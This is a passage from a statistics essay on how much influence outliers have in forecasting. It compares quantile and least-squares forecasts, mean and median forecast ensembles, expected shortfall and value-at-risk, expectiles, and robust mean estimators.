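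As with any median regression, the protection fails if the new case's predictor value is extreme enough to give it more than half the total weight. Allen and colleagues rely on the weaker claim that a quantile line is highly unlikely to pass through an extreme new point.

They also did not test the quantile version. Their simulations used 100 observations and 1,000 repetitions. They fitted least squares and kernel ridge regression, a flexible smoother, and made both robust by removing cases with large residuals and refitting. The forecast intervals had about the right coverage, and an established method did slightly better at most levels.

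For quantile regression, they suggest an algorithm that passes through the data once and nudges the coefficients after each case. The new outcome affects the fit only by which side of the current line it falls on, so two runs are enough to find the bounds. The update rule as printed converges to the $(1-\tau)$-th quantile instead of the $\tau$-th, which makes no difference for the median.

The advantage over OLS disappears when there are enough data to split, because the analyst can fit the regression on one part and take the residuals from the other. The new outcome then doesn't affect the fit, so the bounds are equally narrow for every regression method. Exchangeability fails in most time series, so this guarantee doesn't apply to the autoregression above.

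### Unemployment after COVID-19

Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025) directly compare least-squares and quantile forecasts on real data in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*. They predict the monthly change in the US unemployment rate one month ahead from 130 monthly economic and financial series. They refit the models every month as the sample grew, chose the settings using forecasts for 1980 to 1999, and tested the models on the following years.

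Chi and colleagues make their quantile forecasts with neural networks fitted with the pinball loss, plus a penalty that shrinks the coefficients towards zero. One chart compares these forecasts with a line labelled OLS. After the COVID-19 outbreak, the quantile forecasts remained stable and plausible, while the least-squares forecasts became erratic. Chi and colleagues attribute the difference to the loss function.

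The chart alone can't establish this, because the two sets of forecasts may differ in more than the loss. They list squared loss among the options they explored with the penalty, but they don't state whether the plotted OLS line has one. With 130 predictors, the penalty matters a great deal, as their quantile results show. In the test period, the median forecast with moderate shrinkage had an average pinball loss about 6% below that of a naive forecast, the historical median. Without shrinkage, its loss was 50% above the naive forecast's, and that of a linear version was 13% above. If the plotted OLS line has no penalty, some of its erratic behaviour is probably due to overfitting, which would have harmed a quantile forecast as well.

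The stability of the quantile forecasts could owe as much to the penalty as to the pinball loss. When unemployment jumped by about ten percentage points in April 2020, many of the predictors also took extreme values, and every model used them as inputs for the next forecast. The pinball loss doesn't limit the effect of those inputs, but the penalty does, by keeping the coefficients small.

The comparison also rests on one chart of one event, and Chi and colleagues give no forecast scores for it, so a forecast that looks plausible there may not be accurate. A convincing test would fit a model with each loss, using the same penalty chosen in the same way, and score both models' forecasts over many disturbances.

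### Combining forecasts by mean or median

Researchers have much more evidence on a related question, which is how to combine forecasts from many teams. Here an outlier is one team's wild forecast. The median acts directly on the forecasts being combined, so it limits the harm from a bad input at forecast time, which a fitted quantile line can't do. If 29 teams forecast 400 deaths and one forecasts 40,000, the mean is 1,720 and the median is 400.

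Each team submits its forecast distribution as a list of quantiles, and the organisers combine these level by level, so the combined 0.9-quantile is the mean or median of the teams' 0.9-quantiles. The usual score, where lower is better, is the weighted interval score, which is twice the average pinball loss across all the levels.

*Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) reports on the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, whose combined forecasts were the basis of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's (CDC) official ones. On 15 February 2021, the data for Ohio contained a large spike in reported deaths. Some models carried the spike forward, and forecasts from different teams differed by orders of magnitude. A week later, the data providers had spread the spike over earlier dates.

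The mean and the median had similar scores in most weeks, but the mean occasionally failed badly, as with the Ohio forecasts. For most combinations of period and target, the median had both a better average score and a better worst score. The Hub had already switched from the mean to the median in July 2020. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* describes a similar project, whose organisers chose the median as their main method in the study protocol because they expected it to be more robust to occasional misguided forecasts, such as those caused by technical errors.

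The median works in such cases only if most teams are right. All the teams forecasting Ohio had access to the same faulty data, so their errors were not independent. If more than half of the models had carried the spike forward, the median forecast would have included it too.

Ray and colleagues also found that the median's forecast distributions sat lower than the mean's. This made the median's probabilities less reliable for case forecasts, where all the combined forecasts tended to be too low. The median probably sits lower because epidemic forecasts are skewed, since case counts can grow several-fold but can't fall below zero. Five forecasts of 100, 110, 120, 200 and 400 have a median of 120 and a mean of 186. If the wave is taking off, the high forecasts are right and the mean is closer to the truth. In July 2021, only one model in the Hub predicted the rapid growth at the start of the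 Delta wave, and an equally weighted median barely responds to one model.

Giving more weight to teams with good recent scores helped for deaths but not for cases. For cases, the weights shifted towards the model that had predicted the start of the Delta wave just as the wave neared its peak, and that model went on predicting growth. Over the test period for cases, the average score of the weighted mean was about 2,005 worse than that of the plain median, and the weighted median was about 2,387 worse. A weighted median protects against an extreme forecast only while the model that made it holds a modest share of the weight, just as median regression protects against an outlying outcome only at a point with modest weight.

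### Three influenza seasons

The most recent US evidence is mixed. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) recombined weekly forecasts of influenza hospital admissions for three seasons. They weighted the teams by their scores over the previous 2, 4 or 6 weeks and capped each team's weight at 30%. The table shows national scores relative to the unweighted median, so a figure below 1 is an improvement. Each cell gives the scores for the three training windows, shortest first. The naive forecast repeats the latest value, with a spread based on past weekly changes.

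| Season | Weighted median | Weighted mean | Naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 1.10, 0.97, 0.97 | 2.32, 3.53, 3.59 | 1.43 |
| 2023–24 | 1.02, 1.11, 0.91 | 0.99, 1.05, 0.98 | 1.36 |
| 2024–25 | 0.91, 0.95, 1.08 | 0.80, 0.82, 0.98 | 1.78 |

In 2022–23 the weighted mean scored two to four times worse than the unweighted median and also did worse than the naive forecast. In 2024–25 it was the best method, scoring 20% better than the unweighted median. That season had several peaks and rapid changes, and while admissions were rising, the weighted mean forecast more admissions than the median did and came closer to the actual number.

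Frutos and colleagues don't identify what went wrong in 2022–23, but an outlying forecast from a heavily weighted team may have contributed. If a team at the 30% weight limit forecasts 10,000 admissions too many, the weighted mean rises by 3,000, while a weighted median stays within the range of the other teams' forecasts. The failure was confined to the national forecasts. For individual states and territories in the same season, all the weighted means and medians beat the unweighted median, with scores between 0.87 and 0.95. Frutos and colleagues still suggest the unweighted median as the safer default until one of the weighted methods performs better more consistently.

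In *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) combined a year of COVID-19 forecasts for five European countries, using every eligible subset of the models. The European hub had switched from the mean to the median for robustness, but the two gave very similar results in this test. The mean improved more smoothly as they added models, because the median alternates between picking the middle forecast and averaging the middle two. Choosing the models with the best recent scores brought no clear gain with either method.

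This test may understate the benefit of the median. Becker and colleagues included only models that had submitted forecasts for at least half of the period, which could have removed some of the more erratic ones. The scores are also averages over many weeks, and Ray and colleagues found that the mean's disadvantage came mostly from a few very bad weeks.

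## When is limited influence the wrong thing to want?

A quantile resists extreme values because it does not depend on their size. That is a drawback when the forecast must reflect their size, as in a sales budget or a bank's reserve against losses.

A variable whose logarithm is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is lognormal, with median 1 and mean $e^{1/2} \approx 1.65$. The largest 10% of values account for 39% of the mean. If we multiplied every value above the median by ten, the mean would rise to 14.1 and the median would stay at 1.

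### Adding up median forecasts

Suppose ten shops have independent weekly sales that follow this distribution. The median forecast for each shop is 1, so the ten forecasts sum to 10, but the expected total is 16.5. The median of the total is about 15, so 10 is a poor forecast even for someone who wants the median total. With more shops, average sales per shop approach 1.65, and the sum of the medians falls short of the total by 39%.

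Adding the mean sales of each shop gives the mean of total sales, but this generally doesn't work for quantiles. An increasing transformation of a variable transforms its quantiles in the same way, which can produce a median by accident. If we fit OLS to the logarithm of sales and exponentiate the forecast, we get the median of sales when the noise is normal. Multiplying by $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the log noise, turns it into the mean. This correction assumes normal noise and is sensitive to $\sigma$, with the factor rising from 1.65 at $\sigma = 1$ to 2.05 at $\sigma = 1.2$.

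### Each loss has its own best forecast

Gneiting calls a loss consistent for a target, such as the mean, if forecasting the true target always gives the lowest expected loss. If no other forecast does as well, the loss is strictly consistent, and a target with such a loss is elicitable. Squared error elicits the mean and pinball loss elicits a quantile. Gneiting shows that two percentage losses common in business each elicit the median of a reweighted distribution. For the lognormal variable above, each of the four losses has a different best forecast.

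| Loss | Best forecast | Sum over ten shops |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error divided by the outcome | 0.37 | 3.7 |
| Absolute error | 1 | 10 |
| Squared error | 1.65 | 16.5 |
| Absolute error divided by the forecast | 2.72 | 27.2 |

In three of the four business surveys that Gneiting lists, between 44% and 52% of respondents used the first of these losses, which rewards low forecasts.

No single loss can fairly rank a mean forecast against a median forecast when the data are skewed. Here the mean has the lower average squared error (4.67 against 5.09), but the median has the lower average absolute error (1.13 against 1.26). Gneiting therefore wants the person requesting a forecast to name either the loss or the target in advance. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) notes that it is rarely clear which feature of the distribution a forecaster should report.

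Perhaps a different loss could keep the mean as its target but respond less to outliers. Under mild conditions, every loss that is consistent for the mean has the form

$$\phi(y) - \phi(x) - \phi'(x)(y-x)$$

for a forecast $x$, an outcome $y$ and a convex function $\phi$. Squared error is the case $\phi(x) = x^2$. The derivative with respect to $x$ is $-\phi''(x)(y-x)$, so the best constant forecast for a sample solves $\sum (y_i - x) = 0$ whatever $\phi$ is. For example, the loss $y/x - \log(y/x) - 1$ for positive data grows only linearly in the outcome, yet its best constant forecast is still the sample mean. An estimator with a bounded influence function must therefore have a different target from the mean for at least some distributions.

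### The average beyond the quantile

Banks and insurers forecast large losses, and they call the $\tau$-th quantile of the loss distribution value-at-risk. *Expected Shortfall Regression via Optimization* (2026) defines the expected shortfall as the average of the losses at or beyond that quantile:

$$ES = E[Y \mid Y \ge q_\tau] .$$

To find its influence function, we write it as a minimum over trial values $a$:

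$$ES = \min_a \left\{ a + \frac{E[\max(Y-a,\,0)]}{1-\tau} \right\} .$$

The derivative of the expression in braces is $1 - (1-F(a))/(1-\tau)$, which is zero at $a = q_\tau$. Near a minimum, a small change in $a$ has no first-order effect, so we can hold $a$ at $q_\tau$ while we contaminate the data. What remains is the average of $q_\tau + \max(Y-q_\tau, 0)/(1-\tau)$, and the influence on an average is the value at $y$ minus the average itself:

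$$IF(y) = q_\tau - ES + \frac{\max(y - q_\tau,\,0)}{1-\tau} .$$

At $\tau = 0.99$, the influence on expected shortfall grows 100 times as fast as the influence on the mean once $y$ passes the quantile. The table shows what happens when 0.1% of standard normal data sits at one position. Without this contamination, value-at-risk is 2.33 and expected shortfall is 2.67.

| Position of the bad 0.1% | Shift of the mean | Shift of value-at-risk | Shift of expected shortfall |
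|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.039 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.039 | 9.8 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.039 | 1,000 |

### The case against expected shortfall

*Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures* (Cont, Deguest and Scandolo, 2010) treats this difference as a serious weakness of expected shortfall. It uses 1,000 loss scenarios for a derivatives portfolio from the bank Société Générale. At the 99% level, value-at-risk is \$8.9 million and expected shortfall is \$9.3 million. By the formula above, adding one loss of \$20 million raises expected shortfall by about \$1.1 million, or 12%. A larger added loss would raise expected shortfall further, but value-at-risk would not change further.

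Whether outliers have limited influence on a quantile forecast also depends on how we estimate it. Some analysts fit a normal distribution with mean zero and compute value-at-risk as 2.33 times its standard deviation. Cont and colleagues show that an outlier's influence on this estimate grows with the square of the outlier's size. For standard normal data, a loss of 10 has an influence of about 115 on this estimate and 37 on the ordinary sample quantile.

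Their main theorem concerns subadditivity, the requirement that a combined portfolio's measured risk never exceed the sum of its parts' risks. Value-at-risk can violate it. Suppose two independent loans each lose 100 with probability 0.9%. Each has a 99% value-at-risk of zero, but the chance that at least one defaults is 1.8%, so the pair has a value-at-risk of 100. The expected shortfall is 90 for each loan and about 101 for the pair, which satisfies the requirement because 101 is less than 180.

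Cont and colleagues consider risk measures that are weighted averages of quantiles. Such a measure is subadditive only if the weights never fall as the losses get larger. For it to be robust in Hampel's sense, so that a small change in the distribution has a small effect on the estimates, the weights must be zero near both ends. No set of weights meets both conditions, so Cont and colleagues suggest giving up subadditivity. They cite research finding that value-at-risk is subadditive in most practical applications.

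One compromise is to average value-at-risk over a range of levels that stops short of the largest losses. This bounds the influence of any single loss, but the benefit can disappear in a small sample. If the excluded share is far below $1/n$, the estimate nearly equals expected shortfall, and one extreme loss moves it almost as much.

Kou and Peng (2014), in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, also favour robust measures, and propose replacing the average of the losses beyond the quantile with their median. This "median shortfall" at level 0.99 is the 0.995-quantile. They argue that expected shortfall can also miss a huge loss. Suppose the losses beyond the quantile exceed it by 1 on average, and we mix in a rare excess loss of $n$ with probability $1/(n-1)$. The average excess is then 2 for every $n$, so expected shortfall is the same whether the rare excess loss is 101 or 10,001.

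The example shows that expected shortfall cannot separate a loss's size from its probability. It is still more sensitive to a rare loss than the median excess is. With exponential excess losses, a rare loss of 101 doubles the average excess from 1 to 2 but raises the median excess only from 0.69 to 0.70.

Another objection is that expected shortfall is not elicitable, which matters for forecast evaluation. Gneiting's proof relies on the fact that a forecast that is best under two distributions is also best under any mixture of them. Take $\tau = 0.5$, so that expected shortfall is the average of the upper half. A constant 2 and a variable that equals 4 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise both have an expected shortfall of 2. An equal mixture of the two has an expected shortfall of 2.5, so no loss can make expected shortfall the best forecast in all three cases.

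### The replies

Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, object to Hampel's notion of robustness. Under his definition, two distributions are close if they differ only in a small share of the data, even when their tails are completely different. A robust risk measure must therefore be nearly insensitive to the tail, which is the part that risk managers care about. Even the ordinary mean is not robust in this sense. The paper replaces the division into robust and non-robust measures with an index that runs from zero, for full sensitivity to the tail, to infinity, for Hampel's robustness.

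Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2013), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, argue that large values in finance and insurance are real, not measurement errors. Insurers may even record large claims more accurately than small ones. They add that expected shortfall was invented to correct value-at-risk's lack of sensitivity to large losses.

They measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the data must move to turn one distribution into the other. A change of $d$ in this distance changes expected shortfall by at most $d/(1-\tau)$, so expected shortfall counts as robust. But the multiplier is 100 at the 99% level, and the mean counts as robust too. Their comparison table also wrongly lists the variance as robust in this sense. If all the data are at 0 and $n$ is large, moving a share $1/n$ of them to $\sqrt n$ is a change of only $1/\sqrt n$ in distance,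 but it raises the variance from 0 to nearly 1.

Emmer and colleagues also point out that with 100,000 simulated losses, a 99% expected shortfall uses 1,000 of them, while the quantile depends only on the few around one of them. The expected shortfall estimate is still less precise. Relative to the value being estimated, its standard error is 7% larger than the quantile's for normal data and 2.2 times as large for a Pareto tail with an index of 2.7, roughly that of daily S&P 500 losses. When the index is 2 or less, the variance of the expected shortfall estimate is infinite.

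They have a better answer on forecast evaluation. We can score the quantile forecast with the pinball loss, then hold that forecast fixed and use squared error to score the forecast of the average beyond it.

Once regulators choose a risk measure, banks arrange their portfolios to make it small. Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, prove for several stylised problems that the portfolio with the smallest value-at-risk typically has a large loss just beyond the quantile, which value-at-risk does not measure. Suppose a position loses 1,000 with an estimated probability of 0.9%, and otherwise nothing. If the true probability is 1.1%, its 99% value-at-risk rises from zero to 1,000, while its expected shortfall rises only from 900 to 1,000.

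The optimisation puts a gap in the distribution at the quantile, so value-at-risk loses its usual protection. Embrechts and colleagues acknowledge that when the possible errors include distributions with an infinite mean, minimising expected shortfall from historical data may be as unreliable as minimising value-at-risk.

The two sides agree on the influence functions but disagree about whether a distant loss is usually an error or a real loss. If it is a typing error, the bounded response is right, and redefining distance doesn't make the error harmless. If it is real, a reserve that doesn't depend on its size is too small. An analyst can often find out which it is by checking by hand, because a 99% expected shortfall from 1,000 scenarios depends mainly on the ten largest losses.

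According to *Deep neural expected shortfall regression with tail-robustness* (2025), the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, confirmed that expected shortfall would replace value-at-risk for market risk, and the Swiss Solvency Test uses expected shortfall for insurers.

### Expectiles

An expectile is to the mean what a quantile is to the median. It minimises a squared loss with weight $\tau$ on outcomes above the forecast and $1-\tau$ on outcomes below, so the $\tau$-th expectile $e$ satisfies

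$$\tau\,E[\max(Y-e,0)] = (1-\tau)\,E[\max(e-Y,0)] .$$

At $\tau = 0.5$ the expectile $e$ is the mean. At $\tau = 0.99$, the average amount by which losses fall short of $e$ is 99 times the average amount by which they exceed it. Emmer and colleagues report that expectiles with $\tau \ge 0.5$ are the only coherent, elicitable risk measures that depend only on the loss distribution. Coherence requires subadditivity, among other properties. They still prefer expected shortfall, partly because expectiles can overstate the benefit of diversification when risks move together but not in proportion.

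Expectiles have an unbounded influence function. From the general formula for M-estimators, the influence of a point above $e$ is

$$\frac{\tau\,(y-e)}{\tau\,P(Y>e) + (1-\tau)\,P(Y<e)} .$$

For standard normal data, the 0.99-expectile is 1.72, and its influence grows 19 times as fast as the mean's. That is much slower than the growth for expected shortfall, but the expectile is also smaller than expected shortfall. The expectile that equals the 0.99-quantile, 2.33, has level 0.9985, and its influence grows 87 times as fast as the mean's.

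*Estimation risk in conditional expectiles* (2026) states that expectiles lie below both value-at-risk and expected shortfall at the same level, however thick the tail is. The claim is true for normal data but fails when the variance is infinite. For a Pareto distribution with $\alpha = 1.5$, the 0.99-quantile, which is the value-at-risk, is 21.5, the 0.99-expectile is about 36 and the expected shortfall is about 65.

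### Estimating the mean with limited influence

Someone who needs a mean but distrusts the largest values can use an estimator that is a compromise between the mean and the median. Examples are Huber's estimator with cutoff $k$, the trimmed mean, and the median-of-means, which splits the sample at random into blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of the averages.

For symmetric data, all of these estimators estimate the mean. For skewed data, each has its own target. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) derives the losses that are consistent for the target of Huber's estimator. The table shows the large-sample targets for the lognormal variable. The largest influence is for a very high outlier, and the breakdown point assumes the worst placement of the bad data.

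| Estimator | Target | Largest influence | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.65 | no limit | 0 |
| Median-of-means, blocks of 100 | 1.63 | about 26 | 0.5% |
| Huber, k = 10 | 1.61 | 10 | 50% |
| Median-of-means, blocks of 10 | about 1.5 | about 7 | 5% |
| Trimmed mean, 5% at each end | 1.35 | 4.1 | 5% |
| Huber, k = 1.5 | 1.26 | 1.8 | 50% |
| Median | 1 | 1.25 | 50% |

A tighter limit generally brings a larger bias. More data doesn't remove this bias if the tuning stays fixed, but in small samples the reduction in variance can outweigh it. Huber's estimator with $k = 10$ has a bias of −0.038 and a variance of about $3.40/n$, compared with $4.67/n$ for the sample mean, so its mean squared error is lower up to roughly 870 observations and higher beyond that. Letting the cutoff or the block size grow with the sample reduces the bias, but it also slowly gives up the protection against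 outliers.

Breakdown points are also less reassuring here than they look. With $k = 10$, the estimate shifts by about 0.5, nearly a third of the mean, when 5% of the data are high outliers. Loh notes that Huber's theory relied heavily on symmetric contamination, but errors in skewed data such as sales or claims are rarely symmetric.

The median-of-means has two further drawbacks. Different random splits of the same data give different estimates. If the data have finite variance, the estimator's variance with many blocks approaches 1.57 times that of the sample mean, just as the median's does for normal data.

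In return, the median-of-means gives a better guarantee against rare large errors. If we know only that the data have standard deviation $\sigma$, the best general bound says that the sample mean misses by more than $31.6\,\sigma/\sqrt n$ in at most one in a thousand samples, and for some distributions it does almost that badly. The median-of-means with 56 blocks reduces the bound to about $15\,\sigma/\sqrt n$ at the same probability.

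The mathematician Olivier Catoni reduced it further in 2012, to about $3.9\,\sigma/\sqrt n$ in large samples. Catoni's estimator $\theta$ solves $\sum \psi(a(y_i - \theta)) = 0$ with

$$\psi(u) = \log\!\left(1 + u + \tfrac{u^2}{2}\right) \quad \text{for } u \ge 0, \qquad \psi(-u) = -\psi(u) .$$

The influence is unbounded but grows only logarithmically. The constant $a$ shrinks as the sample grows, and is about 0.12 for 1,000 observations with $\sigma = 1$ and a failure probability of one in a thousand. For standard normal data, a value of 100 then has an influence of about 37, compared with 100 for the mean, and a value of 10,000 has an influence of about 113, compared with 10,000.

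With 1,000 lognormal observations and $a$ scaled to their standard deviation, the target is about 1.64. The bias of 0.013 is small beside the sample mean's standard error of 0.068. However, the analyst must know $\sigma$, or an upper limit on it, and must choose the confidence level before computing the estimate. Outliers make $\sigma$ hard to estimate because they inflate the result of the usual formula.

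These estimators suit an analyst who believes the extreme values are errors, or real but too few to estimate the mean well. They can't recover information the sample lacks. If a loss that occurs once in 10,000 cases accounts for half the mean, a sample of 1,000 will usually not contain it, and every estimator in the table will then greatly underestimate the mean.

### M-quantiles

The same compromise exists for other levels. Bianchi and Salvati (2011) study M-quantiles in *Asymptotic properties and variance estimators of the M-quantile regression coefficients estimators*. Breckling and Chambers introduced M-quantiles in 1988. An M-quantile at level $\tau$ minimises a symmetric loss with weight $\tau$ on outcomes above the forecast and $1-\tau$ on those below. Absolute error gives the quantile, squared error gives the expectile, and Huber's loss gives something in between.

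For standard normal data at level 0.9, the quantile is 1.28, the M-quantile with a Huber cutoff of 1 is 0.99, and the expectile is 0.86. A high outlier has an influence of at most 5.7 on this M-quantile and 5.13 on the quantile, but its influence on the expectile has no limit.

The continuous $\psi$ also avoids the jumps that a single observation can cause in a sample quantile. In regression, though, it is no safer than the quantile against leverage points.

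An M-quantile is harder to interpret than a quantile. About 84% of normal data lie below the 0.9 M-quantile above, and that share changes with the cutoff and the shape of the distribution. A shop needs the 0.9 quantile to stock enough to meet demand in nine weeks out of ten, and the mean to forecast its yearly revenue.
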